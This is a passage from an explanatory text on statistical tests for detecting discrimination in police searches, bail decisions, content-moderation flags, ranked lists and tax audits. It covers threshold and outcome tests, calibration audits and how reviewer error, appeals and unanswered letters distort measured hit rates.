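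### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues estimate the thresholds directly. Their threshold test begins with a model of how each traffic stop produces data.

1. An officer in department *d* stops a driver of race *r* and judges that the driver has a probability *p* of carrying contraband. Across stops, *p* follows a beta distribution with mean *φ*<sub>rd</sub> and concentration *λ*<sub>rd</sub>. The higher the concentration, the more alike the drivers are.
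2. The officer searches if *p* is at least *t*<sub>rd</sub>, the threshold for that race in that department.
3. A search finds contraband with probability *p*.

Each combination of race and department has three unknowns (mean, concentration and threshold) but only two observed rates, the search rate and the hit rate. Many thresholds would fit those two rates, as the example of the red and blue drivers showed.

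To reduce the number of unknowns, the model assumes that race and department contribute separately to risk:

logit *φ*<sub>rd</sub> = *φ*<sub>r</sub> + *φ*<sub>d</sub>

log *λ*<sub>rd</sub> = *λ*<sub>r</sub> + *λ*<sub>d</sub>

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. If the odds of carrying contraband are 1.5 times as high for one race as for another in Raleigh, they must be 1.5 times as high in every other city. The thresholds can still vary. With four racial groups and 100 departments, there are 800 observed rates, two for each combination of race and department. Three separate unknowns per combination would total 1,200, but the assumption reduces that to 606.

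The pooling works because departments search at different rates. A department that searches often will search lower-risk people than one that searches rarely, so differences in hit rates between departments help the model estimate the shape of the risk distribution. The model also pulls estimates for departments with few stops towards the state average.

Three groups and five departments are enough for the observed rates to outnumber the unknowns. With two groups, there are two more unknowns than observed rates, however many departments take part. The rates alone then can't determine the unknowns, so the analyst must also rely on prior distributions, which express what values seemed plausible beforehand.

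### What the threshold test found in North Carolina

The data cover 4.5 million stops by the state's 100 largest local police departments between 2009 and 2014. Simoiu and colleagues left out the state patrol, which made 47% of all stops but only 12% of searches.

| Driver | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold | 95% credible interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
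| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

The hit rates for White and Black drivers differ by three points, but the estimated thresholds differ by eight. Asian drivers have a lower hit rate than Black drivers and nearly the same threshold as White drivers. Ranking the groups by hit rate would therefore put Black and Asian drivers in the wrong order.

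In Raleigh, officers searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of White drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. The outcome test would suggest discrimination against White drivers. The threshold test suggests the opposite, with thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for White drivers, because its model estimates that a small number of the Black drivers were obviously high-risk. Some independent evidence supports this estimate. Stops of Black drivers in Raleigh were three times as likely as stops of White drivers to lead to a search because the officer had seen suspected contraband, and searches of that kind succeeded 52% of the time across the full dataset.

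Simoiu and colleagues checked their result in several ways. They analysed each year, time of day, age group and gender separately, and still found lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers than for White drivers. When they replaced race with the day of the week or the season, the thresholds hardly differed, as one would hope. Letting the threshold vary at random from stop to stop also made little difference to the result.

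They then restricted the analysis to searches based on probable cause, which require stronger evidence. The estimated thresholds became 40% for White drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. Thresholds should rise under a stricter legal standard, but the White threshold rose by 25 percentage points and the Black threshold by only one. White drivers still faced the highest estimated threshold, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which searches one counts.

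A deeper objection, from Gaebler and Goel, is that the estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone don't determine them. (Goel also helped design the threshold test.) For example, officers statewide searched about one Black driver in 20, and the drivers they searched had an average risk of 29%. If most of those searched were fairly similar, the threshold could be 20%. If a few carried drugs in plain view and the rest were barely suspicious, it could be 7%. Pooling departments narrows the possibilities, but the estimates still depend partly on the beta curve.

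The model reproduces the observed search rates to within about 0.1 percentage points and the hit rates to within about 3. But nobody observed the thresholds, and a different curve might fit the rates equally well while implying different thresholds. Even if the estimated threshold gap is correct, it may not come from prejudice. Officers might search on weaker suspicion when they suspect cocaine rather than marijuana, and the records don't include the suspected offence.

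An outside auditor could apply the same method to a platform that publishes flag rates and hit rates for each language in each country, with countries taking the place of police departments. The auditor would have to assume that a language's relative risk is the same in every country, which is doubtful because Spanish posts in Spain and Spanish posts in the United States come from different people arguing about different things. The beta curve might also fit badly if nearly all posts are harmless and a few spam campaigns produce thousands of near-certain violations.

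### The robust outcome test

Gaebler and Goel's robust outcome test combines the outcome test with the benchmark test and does not assume a particular curve. If a system flags one group more often than another, and its flags of that group are correct less often, that group faces a lower threshold. If only one of these is true, the test is inconclusive.

This rule prevents some of the false alarms that base rates cause. In the scam example, the platform applied one threshold to both groups. It flagged 116 posts from the group with more scams, with a hit rate of 86%, and 68 posts from the other group, with a hit rate of 74%. The ordinary outcome test would wrongly suggest that the platform used a lower threshold for the group with fewer scams. The robust test would avoid this error because the platform also flagged that group less often.

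The result depends on a condition called the monotone likelihood ratio. Among items with the same true risk, the share from group B must either never fall or never rise as that risk increases. Equivalently, if *f*<sub>A</sub>(*r*) and *f*<sub>B</sub>(*r*) are the densities of the two groups' risk distributions, the ratio *f*<sub>B</sub>(*r*) / *f*<sub>A</sub>(*r*) must never switch between rising and falling. The group whose share never falls is then riskier in a strong sense.

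The proof uses the fact that, under this condition, the riskier group's flag rate and hit rate are both at least as high as the other group's at any shared threshold. Suppose a system flags group B more often than group A and has a lower hit rate for B, but B's threshold is at least as high as A's.

- If B is the less risky group, the system would flag B no more often than A at A's threshold. Raising B's threshold can only reduce its flag rate. B's flag rate therefore can't be higher than A's, which contradicts what the auditor observed.
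- If B is the riskier group, its hit rate at A's threshold would be at least as high as A's. Raising B's threshold can only increase its hit rate. B's hit rate therefore can't be lower than A's, which is also a contradiction.

B's threshold must be lower than A's. The auditor doesn't have to know which group is riskier, because one of the two comparisons is reliable either way. Gaebler and Goel also prove a version for decision makers who become steadily more likely to act as risk rises, instead of applying a sharp threshold.

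### When the robust test fails

The condition fails when one group's risks are much more spread out than the other's, as it did for the bank that lent to everyone at least 50% likely to repay. The group with the wider spread made up a large share of both the safest and riskiest applicants, and a small share of those in between.

Gaebler and Goel show in *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that, for beta distributions, the condition holds exactly when two different curves cross once. The red and blue drivers whose thresholds could be reversed don't satisfy it, because the blue drivers' risks are far more spread out. In that example, the robust test would identify the wrong group as the victims, just as the two simpler tests did.

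Automated systems can fail the condition simply because a model is less accurate on one group's posts. In the earlier example of weaker predictions, both groups had a threshold of 80%, but the model gave group B's riskiest posts and some moderately risky ones the same score.

| Risk, given what the model can detect | Group A posts | Group B posts | Group B's share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 800 | 800 | 50% |
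| 60% | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| 80% | 0 | 150 | 100% |
| 90% | 100 | 0 | 0% |

Group B's share falls, rises and falls again. The system flags 150 of group B's posts with a hit rate of 80%, and 100 of group A's with a hit rate of 90%. Both parts of the robust test wrongly indicate a lower threshold for group B. An auditor should therefore be cautious about a positive result for a language or dialect that the model handles badly, even though the system may be treating those users worse in other ways.

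Gaebler and Goel checked how often real data come close to meeting the condition. They estimated risk distributions for online loan applicants, defendants awaiting trial, pedestrians stopped by police and law school applicants. In all four, the group shares rose or fell fairly steadily as risk increased. They then used these distributions, which met the condition only approximately, to simulate decisions with many pairs of thresholds. When the robust test gave a result, it was almost always right about which group faced discrimination, whereas the ordinary outcome test often suggested discrimination against the group that the simulated decision makers had favoured.

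The test often gives inconclusive results. If one group has a much higher base rate, it tends to have both the higher flag rate and the higher hit rate even when its threshold is somewhat lower. In that case, the test detects only severe double standards. An operator shouldn't take an inconclusive result to mean that there is no discrimination.

### The California results

Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California law enforcement agencies in 2022. It indicated that 33 agencies searched Black people on weaker evidence than White people, and that 32 searched Hispanic people on weaker evidence than White people. Nearly all the other comparisons were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies searched White people on weaker evidence than Black people, which Gaebler and Goel consider implausible given earlier research.

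Nearly all the robust test's findings are of discrimination against Black people rather than White people, but this imbalance adds little evidence, because the test can indicate discrimination against a group only if officers search that group more often. Where officers search Black people more often than White people, the test can only indicate discrimination against Black people or give no result. The 33 positive findings are still evidence of discrimination, because searches of Black people also succeeded less often in those agencies.

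Gaebler and Goel couldn't verify the monotone likelihood ratio condition in these data, because officers record many details only when they search. They rely on the similar police data in which the condition approximately held.

The 100 North Carolina departments allow a rough comparison of the robust test with the threshold test. In 57 departments, officers searched Black drivers more often than White drivers and found contraband in a smaller share of those searches, so the robust test would indicate a lower threshold for Black drivers. It would be inconclusive in 42 and would indicate a lower threshold for White drivers in one. The threshold test found lower thresholds for Black drivers in nearly all 100 departments, but its additional findings depend on stronger assumptions.

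The robust test is attractive for auditing a model mainly because it needs very little data. Someone outside the company could apply it with just a flag rate and a hit rate for each of two groups. Like the ordinary outcome test, it can also detect inflated scores when the written threshold is the same for everyone.

### Measuring borderline cases

A marginal outcome test compares borderline cases directly. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, applied it to bail judges. Courts often assign defendants to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. The extra defendants whom lenient judges release are near the margin, and their misconduct rate measures the risk there. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang concluded that judges in Miami and Philadelphia were biased against Black defendants.

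As an example of the calculation, suppose a platform randomly assigns posts to a lenient team and a strict team of content moderators, and each team receives 10,000 posts from each group.

| | Lenient team: removed | Lenient team: violations | Strict team: removed | Strict team: violations | Violations among the extra removals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 1,000 | 820 | 1,200 | 940 | 120 of 200 (60%) |
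| Group B | 1,000 | 880 | 1,200 | 960 | 80 of 200 (40%) |

Group B has the higher hit rate with both teams, 88% against 82% with the lenient team and 80% against 78% with the strict team. But among the additional posts the strict team removes, 40% of group B's are violations, compared with 60% of group A's. Group B therefore faces the lower standard for removal at the margin, and the ordinary outcome test points to the wrong group.

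The calculation assumes that the strict team removes everything the lenient team would remove, plus more. If the strict team understands group B's dialect less well, it will remove different posts, and the extra 200 won't represent either team's margin. Hull explains that researchers either assume all judges rank cases the same way or model how their rankings differ.

Hull also shows that the way marginal rates change can reveal more than a single comparison. If a decision maker ranks defendants by an accurate prediction of misconduct, the marginal defendant should become riskier as the decision maker releases more people. Hull cites Feigenberg and Miller's (2020) work on Texas traffic stops, where troopers seemed to search more or less at random among drivers who looked alike in the records, but searched minority drivers more often. With random searches, every driver searched has the same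 expected risk, so the marginal outcome test found no bias despite the unequal treatment. A flat curve of marginal hit rates would have shown that the troopers weren't ranking drivers by risk.

In *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020) object that a decision maker may vary the threshold for reasons unrelated to race. A platform might require 80% certainty before removing a news outlet's post and 50% before removing anyone else's. If half of group A's borderline posts come from news outlets, the average risk of those borderline posts is 65%. If only a tenth of group B's do, the average is 53%. The marginal outcome test finds a 12-point gap even though the thresholds don't depend on group. They conclude that the test is generally informative about bias only if the threshold depends on nothing but race.

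Hull replies that this conclusion comes from their definition of bias, which requires the researcher to specify what information the judge has. A judge's impression of a defendant in a short interview is hard to specify even in principle. Under his own definition, decisions are biased if no set of information could explain them as accurate predictions with a single threshold.

This answers the objection better for judges than for platforms. In the news example, no set of information would make the removals consistent with accurate predictions and a single threshold, so Hull's definition would count a policy protecting journalism as racial bias. Many people would want to discuss the policy before calling it biased. But an auditor of a model can read the written rules and compare groups separately among news outlets and among other accounts.

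A flagging system usually applies one model to every item, so there are no strict and lenient judges to compare. The operator can create the same variation by applying a slightly lower threshold to randomly chosen items. The violation rate among each group's additional flags then measures that group's violation rate near the threshold. But anyone who can change the threshold can presumably also see the scores, and can study items near the threshold without flagging them.

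### When the auditor sees only a ranking

Some systems rank items without an explicit threshold. A moderation queue might put the most suspicious posts first, and reviewers work down it until the end of the day. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) adapts Becker's argument to this situation.

If a system ranks items by their true expected outcome, an item should do at least as well on average as the one just below it. This should be true whichever groups the two items belong to. In symbols, if *Y*<sub>k</sub> is the outcome of the item in position *k*, then

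E[*Y*<sub>k</sub> − *Y*<sub>k+1</sub> | groups of the items] ≥ 0.

Suppose that when a group B post sits directly above a group A post, the group A post is more often a violation. Swapping them would have improved the queue, so the system must be overrating group B's risk. Roth and colleagues prove that inequalities of this type are the only testable consequences of unbiased ranking when the auditor sees only the positions, groups and outcomes.

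Roth and colleagues tried the test on InstaJobs, a LinkedIn algorithm that notified members about job openings. The algorithm scored each member on how likely they were to apply and to attract a recruiter's attention. For each of about 193,000 jobs, the researchers used these scores to rank up to 11 notified members, then compared members who were next to each other in the ranking.

When a woman ranked directly above a man, the man had the better outcome on average in all ten positions, and in eight of them, taken separately, the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. When a man ranked directly above a woman, the man also did better, as the ranking implied. The algorithm was underrating men relative to women. Roth and colleagues had the scores, so they could check this conclusion, and they found that men did have better outcomes than women with the same score. LinkedIn has since retired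 that version of the algorithm.

The test can miss a small bias. The higher of two neighbours is usually a little better, so the system can overrate one group slightly without reversing the average order. Longer lists reduce this problem because their neighbours are more alike. Position can also affect the outcome, since people click more on whatever is at the top. Similarly, a moderator who knows that a post came first in the queue may be more likely to call it a violation. An auditor of a moderation queue should therefore have the posts judged in random order.

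### Sampling at the threshold

An auditor who has the scores can measure the effective threshold directly. Suppose a platform flags posts that score at least 70%. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a narrow band around the threshold, such as 68% to 72%.
2. Draw posts at random from each group within the band, with the same number from each group at each score.
3. Have reviewers judge the posts without seeing the score, the author's recorded group or whether the system flagged the post.
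4. Compare the groups' violation rates.

If 70% of group A's posts in the band are violations but only 60% of group B's are, the platform is flagging group B's posts at a true risk about ten percentage points lower than group A's. A marginal outcome test would measure the same gap.

The matching in the second step matters because scores vary within a band. In a wider band of 65% to 75%, group A's posts might mostly score 74% and group B's 66%, which would produce an eight-point gap between the groups even if the scores were perfectly calibrated. Sampling below the threshold as well as above it keeps the estimate centred on the threshold. It also prevents reviewers from assuming that the system has already flagged every post they see.

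Below the threshold the operator usually has no verdicts, so this method requires new reviews. The number depends on how small a gap the auditor wants to detect. For two groups with violation rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the usual approximation for the sample size in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

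The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For rates of 60% and 70%,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353.

That makes 706 posts, or about 35 hours of work at three minutes each. With only 100 posts per group, the auditor would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting the same gap.

| Comparison | Posts per group |
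|---|---:|
| 60% against 70%, with an 80% chance of detection | 353 |
| 60% against 70%, with a 90% chance of detection | 473 |
| 65% against 70%, with an 80% chance of detection | 1,372 |
| 60% against 70%, when comparing all pairs of five groups | 600 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. Comparing five groups means ten pairs, so the last row uses a stricter standard for each pair to keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%.

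These figures assume that every post is independent. If the sample contains five posts from each account, and verdicts on posts by the same author have a correlation of 0.2, the auditor needs 1.8 times as many posts, or about 635 per group. Sampling one post per account avoids this increase.

Like every other test that uses outcomes, the method works only if the reviewers are right. Even when the recorded group of the post's author is hidden, reviewers can still see the post's dialect, which may bias their judgments.

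### Errors that cancel within a group

A group can look well calibrated at the threshold even when the model overrates the risk of some of the group's posts and underrates others. If half of group B's posts in the band are sarcasm with a true risk of 50%, and half are coded threats with a true risk of 90%, the average is 70%, so the group looks well calibrated at a 70% threshold.

*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit for errors that cancel in this way. The audit uses one set of data to sort cases into "pockets" that are similar in the features that predict the outcome, and a separate set to measure the model's average error in each pocket, overall and by group. The separation prevents a chance result that made a pocket look bad in the first set from also being counted as evidence.

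One example is a score that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. In publicly released synthetic data based on the original patients, the score predicted an average of 1.35 chronic conditions, and the actual average was 1.36. But it predicted 0.78 too few in a subgroup containing the sickest third of cases, and between 0.19 and 0.72 too many in the four healthier subgroups.

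The score also underpredicted illness more for Black patients than for White patients, by 0.65 conditions. The pockets show two reasons. Black patients were more likely to be in the sickest pocket (49% against 33%), where the score was too low for everyone. Within that pocket, the score also underpredicted illness more for Black patients, by 0.61 conditions. Improving predictions for very sick patients in general would address the first problem but might not fix the second.

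Comparing groups within a pocket takes a lot of data. Modenesi and colleagues require at least 100 cases in each cell they compare and, for yes-or-no outcomes, at least ten expected events and ten expected non-events. In their analysis of a score for intensive care patients, they could compare Black and White patients in only two pockets of the main map. They couldn't compare Hispanic and White patients at all, because the Hispanic patients were concentrated in a few hospitals. The audit also averages over all the scores in a pocket, so it complements sampling at the threshold but doesn't replace it.

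### Gaps created by the estimator

An audit can also find a gap that doesn't exist. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) withdraws its preliminary version's findings that a deepfake detector was less well calibrated for some groups defined by gender, age and skin appearance. A fault in how the software calculated calibration error had produced those findings.

The usual method sorts items by score, divides them into bins of equal size and compares each bin's average score with its share of fakes. This can misstate the error when many items have the same score. Suppose 83 of 100 videos are fake and the detector gives every video a score of 83%. The scores are useless for telling fakes from real videos, but they are perfectly calibrated. If the file lists the real videos first, sorting by score leaves them in that order. The first bins contain only real videos, with an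 apparent error of 83 points, and the later ones contain only fakes, with an apparent error of 17. The weighted average is about 28 points, although the true error is zero.

In one of Biswas's datasets, the faulty method reported an error of 0.268 instead of the correct 0.008. The fault is worst where a detector performs badly, because recalibrating its scores then tends to give many items the same value. The fault can therefore make a group look mistreated when the detector is merely weak for that group. Biswas fixed the problem by ordering tied items at random. The error for the worst-scoring group fell from 0.115 to 0.066, and none of the gaps between groups was distinguishable from zero.

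The corrected result doesn't prove that the detector is equally calibrated for everyone. The evaluation data contained frames from only 70 people, which Biswas acknowledges is too few to detect gaps of the size that remained.

Sampling at the threshold removes the need for bins, but many posts can still have the same score. If 5,000 posts all score exactly 70%, an auditor who takes the first 353 in the database may get the oldest ones, or those from a single country. The auditor should choose among the tied posts at random.

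### Data required for each test

| Test | Data required | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome test | Hit rates by group | Groups have different risk distributions |
| Robust outcome test | Hit rates and flag rates by group | One group's risks are more spread out, often because the model understands it less well |
| Threshold test | Hit rates and flag rates for at least three groups in several places | Risk doesn't follow the assumed curve, or groups differ in different ways from place to place |
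| Comparison of officers or reviewers | Hit rates and flag rates by group and by the decision maker's own group | All decision makers share the same bias |
| Ranked-list test | Order, group and outcome of neighbouring items | The bias is too small to reverse the order, or position affects the outcome |
| Marginal outcome test | Outcomes by group under stricter and more lenient decisions, assigned at random | Decision makers rank cases differently, or thresholds vary for reasons unrelated to group |
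| Sampling at the threshold | Scores, groups and new blind reviews on both sides of the threshold | Reviewers are biased, or errors cancel within a group |
| Local calibration audit | Scores, groups, outcomes and detailed features for many cases | Errors cancel within a pocket, or pockets are too small to test |

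## What counts as a hit

Every test that uses outcomes assumes that reviewers recognise violations equally well in every group, the second premise of the hit-rate inference. This assumption nearly holds for police searches. But a flagged post or benefit claim becomes a hit only when a reviewer judges it hateful or fraudulent, and some of those judgements are wrong.

Let *H* be the true hit rate, *s* the share of flagged violations that reviewers confirm, and *w* the share of innocent flagged items that they wrongly confirm. The measured hit rate is then

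*M* = *Hs* + (1 − *H*)*w*.

Suppose 80% of group A's flags are right and its reviewers make no mistakes. Only 60% of group B's flags are right, but reviewers wrongly confirm half of the wrong ones. For every 100 flags in group B, reviewers confirm 60 violations and 20 innocent posts, so the measured hit rate is 80%, the same as group A's.

Reviewers who read a group's language poorly can make the opposite error. If 80% of flags are right in each of two groups, but reviewers fail to recognise a quarter of the violations flagged in one group, perhaps because the threats are in slang, that group's measured hit rate is 60%. An auditor would see a 20-point gap between groups whose true hit rates are equal.

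| | True hit rate | Violations confirmed | Innocent posts wrongly confirmed | Measured hit rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A, accurate review | 80% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Group B, reviewers too ready to confirm | 60% | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Group B, reviewers miss violations | 80% | 75% | 0% | 60% |
| Group B, reviewers make both errors | 60% | 75% | 37.5% | 60% |

In the last row, the measured hit rate is correct only because the reviewers' errors cancel out. They miss 15 of the 60 violations and wrongly confirm 15 of the 40 innocent posts, so 30 of their 100 verdicts are wrong.

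If reviewers have the same error rates for both groups, the measured gap in hit rates is the true gap multiplied by *s* − *w*, where *s* is the share of violations they confirm and *w* is the share of innocent posts they wrongly confirm as violations. Reviewers who confirm 90% of violations and 20% of innocent posts would turn a 20-point gap into a 14-point one. These errors make the outcome test less sensitive, but they don't reverse its result unless reviewers confirm innocent posts more often than violations.

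An auditor can try to correct for the errors by having better-qualified reviewers recheck a sample to estimate *s* and *w*. The true hit rate is then (*M* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*). For group B in the first example, this is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 60%. The result is sensitive to these estimates, though, and would have been 67% if the recheck had put *w* at 40% instead of 50%.

Better-qualified reviewers may also disagree with each other. Earlier work had found that moderators disagree at "modest, but concerning rates", so Koshy and Choi (2024), in *Venire*, built a tool that sends contentious Reddit cases to several moderators. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had three trained native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets and found only moderate agreement about which were hateful.

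These disagreements also affect the models. Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, warned that moderation models reflect the norms of the people who label their training data. If the same people later review the flags, they will confirm their own mistakes, as in the earlier example where biased reviewers raised the hit rate from 75% to 87.5%.

### Reviewers who can see the flag

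A reviewer usually knows that a model flagged the post under review. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how much a model's suggestion sways the person checking it. They asked 410 online workers to tag excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes from a list. Some worked unaided, while others saw tags suggested by a language model. Five people judged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it.

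On the New York excerpts, majorities of workers who couldn't see GPT-4's suggestions chose 40% of the tags it had suggested, compared with 81–87% for majorities who could see them. This share is GPT-4's hit rate with the workers as judges, and it doubled although the model had not changed. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines the hit rate and the catch rate, rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

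The effect on professional moderators could be much smaller. Tagging themes is vaguer than applying a platform's rules, and Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists might resist suggestions better than online workers do.

Even moderate anchoring matters, because it shrinks the gap between groups' measured hit rates when it affects every group equally. Suppose reviewers accept the flag without question half the time and otherwise judge accurately. True hit rates of 80% and 60% would then be measured as 90% and 80%. If reviewers defer more often when they are unsure of a dialect, the measured hit rate will rise most for the group whose posts they understand least.

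Suggestions can also make reviewers less biased. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to judge disputes between consumers and merchants on a Chinese review platform. People judging without suggestions tended to side with the more powerful party. Suggestions labelled as coming from AI reduced most of these biases but amplified a few. However, the researchers had prepared the suggestions from real moderators' verdicts and made sure they were good. An auditor can't assume that a model's flags are equally good, since the audit is meant to test that.

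A second model is a cheap reviewer, but its errors may not be independent of the flagging model's. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran four language models on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 test statements with known answers. All four models got the same statement wrong 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Many of these shared errors involved abuse of individuals, which the models treated as hate speech more readily than HateCheck does. A reviewing model with the same tendency would confirm the flagging model's mistakes.

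Blind review, as in sampling at the threshold, removes the anchor. The British government has used it for its benefit-payment model.

### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

Hiding the flag doesn't help a reviewer who misreads the post. For example, Maarten Sap and co-authors pointed out in 2019 that annotators too readily label tweets in African American English as abusive. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves to express solidarity or pride, are a related problem. When Wang and Song looked for groups that their four models wrongly flagged more often, most of the differences came from reclaimed slurs.

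The natural remedy is to have members of the group do the reviewing. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested whether that produces a reliable answer. From about 12,000 posts, they selected 100 for each of three words: the n-word, the f-word (a slur against gay men) and the b-word. Twenty-one people from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities each judged posts containing a word their own community had reclaimed. They recorded whether the word was derogatory, whom it targeted, and whether they would want a moderation model to report the post, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then that the author didn't.

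The annotators agreed very little. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 on whether to report a post by a member of the group. For posts by outsiders, it was about 0.25 for two of the words and −0.06 for the n-word. Alpha can be close to zero even when nearly everyone gives the same answer, because answers that vary so little would mostly match by chance, and this may explain part of the n-word result. But alpha never exceeded 0.33 even on the simpler question of whether a word was derogatory.

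Chance and colleagues also compared the answers with scores from Perspective API, a widely used Google tool that rates text for toxicity. For posts containing the n-word, the share of annotators who wanted the post reported differed from Perspective's score by an average of 14 points when they supposed the author was not Black and 42 points when they supposed the author was Black. Perspective scored all of these posts at 40% or higher. It also gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once that used the British slang word for them.

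The study is small, with six to nine people judging each word, all recruited through networks for people working in AI. They received no training and saw only the text of each post. Professional reviewers who had a detailed rule and could see the surrounding thread would probably agree more often. Still, if reviewers from the group disagree this much, an auditor can't treat one such reviewer's verdict as the truth.

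An auditor needs a rule for combining several reviewers' verdicts on a post into one. Suppose five reviewers judge 100 flagged posts from each of two groups. In group A, all five confirm 55 posts and nobody confirms the other 45. In group B, all five confirm 30 posts, three confirm another 20, two confirm another 30 and nobody confirms the last 20.

| A post is a hit if | Group A's hit rate | Group B's hit rate |
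|---|---:|---:|
| All five reviewers confirm it | 55% | 30% |
| A majority confirms it | 55% | 50% |
| One reviewer, chosen at random, confirms it | 55% | 54% on average |
| At least one reviewer confirms it | 55% | 80% |

The same verdicts can make group B's hit rate much lower than group A's, about equal to it, or much higher, depending on the rule for counting hits. An auditor should therefore choose the rule before seeing the results and ideally report whether another rule would have changed them.

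Reclaimed language also complicates blind review. Hiding the author's group guards against prejudice, but many of the annotators' verdicts depended on whether they thought the author belonged to that group. A reviewer who knows nothing about the author may assume the author is an outsider and confirm flags that a better-informed reviewer would reject. One compromise is to show reviewers the thread and public profile that other users can see, while still hiding the score and the flag. Chance and colleagues oppose using a system to predict authors' identities, because such predictions would support surveillance.

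Misreading can also hide violations. Wang and Song took 421 statements, 325 of them hateful, and made a version of each for seven groups, changing only the group's name. Two of the four models they tested missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models' explanations often treated the statements about women as personal dislike, and giving the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap. If the worse of these models reviewed flags that were 80% correct, the measured hit rate would be roughly seven points lower for posts about women than for identical posts about other groups.

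### Appeals and unanswered letters

A platform that can't review all its flags may use appeals to find its mistakes. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users in the European Union contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own appeal systems, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. The error rate across all moderation decisions may differ, because most users never appeal.

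Differences in who appeals can also create a gap between groups. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts from each of two groups, including 200 wrongly removed posts in each group, and always decides appeals correctly. Half of the wronged users in group A appeal, compared with a tenth of those in group B. In both groups, 5% of the users whose posts broke the rules also appeal.

| | Group A | Group B |
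|---|---:|---:|
| True hit rate | 80% | 80% |
| Appeals | 140 | 60 |
| Successful appeals | 100 | 20 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 71% | 33% |
| Hit rate if every removal that stands counts as a hit | 90% | 98% |

Group B's flags seem more accurate only because its users complain less. They might struggle with the language of the appeal form, or have learned not to expect an appeal to succeed. The European figures also include disputes that users took to independent bodies, which overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they resolved. These users may have unusually strong cases, so this figure isn't a general error rate either.

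Appeals set an upper limit on the hit rate. If a platform correctly reverses 10% of its removals, at most 90% of them were right. Appeals are also a good way to find out what kinds of mistakes a model makes.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has the reverse problem because it counts silence against the taxpayer. When it audits a claim for a tax credit, it often holds back the refund and writes to ask for documents. If nobody replies, it refuses the credit and records the audit as a "change", which counts as a hit. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that 25% to 36% of the audits chosen by the main selection system for these cases ended without a reply in fiscal years 2017 to 2022. IRS officials said their research had found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond than others.

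Suppose taxpayers don't respond to 30% of audits in one group and 45% in another, and that 80% of the answered audits in each group find an error. If unanswered audits count as hits, the recorded hit rates are 86% and 89%. But if half of the taxpayers who didn't respond were entitled to their refunds, the true hit rates would be 71% and 66.5%, and the group with the higher recorded rate would have the lower true rate.

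Far fewer than half of the taxpayers who didn't respond may have been eligible. IRS officials told GAO that past research didn't suggest that many of them were. The officials also said they estimated the overstatement to be similar for Black taxpayers and others. GAO recommended calculating the rate with and without unanswered audits to show how much those audits affect it. The IRS agreed and said in January 2025 that it planned to present the separate rates that June. GAO lists the recommendation as open.

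### Items that nobody reviews

Reviewers see few of the items that a model doesn't flag, so the model's selections determine which items get a verdict. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. An operator can know its hit rate precisely without knowing how many violations it missed or what its base rates are.

The problem gets worse when developers retrain a model on its own confirmed flags. Suppose a phrase from some dialect appears in 100 posts, 40 of them violations, and the model gives all 100 a score of 80%. Reviewers who can see the flags confirm the 40 violations and 40 of the 60 innocent posts. The new training data contains 80 confirmed violations among the 100 posts, so the retrained model scores them at 80% again and appears perfectly calibrated when checked against that data.

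Missed violations can persist in the same way. If the model gives a coded threat a score of 10%, no reviewer sees it, and the next model has no confirmed example to learn from. If the developers treat all unflagged posts as innocent, they teach the next model that the threat is harmless.

The IRS's audit system could be reinforcing its own errors in this way. It ranks returns with a model that looks for patterns in past audits that ended in a change, including unanswered ones. GAO warned that the IRS might be selecting the kinds of taxpayers who don't answer letters instead of those who make mistakes. The IRS planned to test new models with and without the unanswered audits.

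### What a random sample can repair

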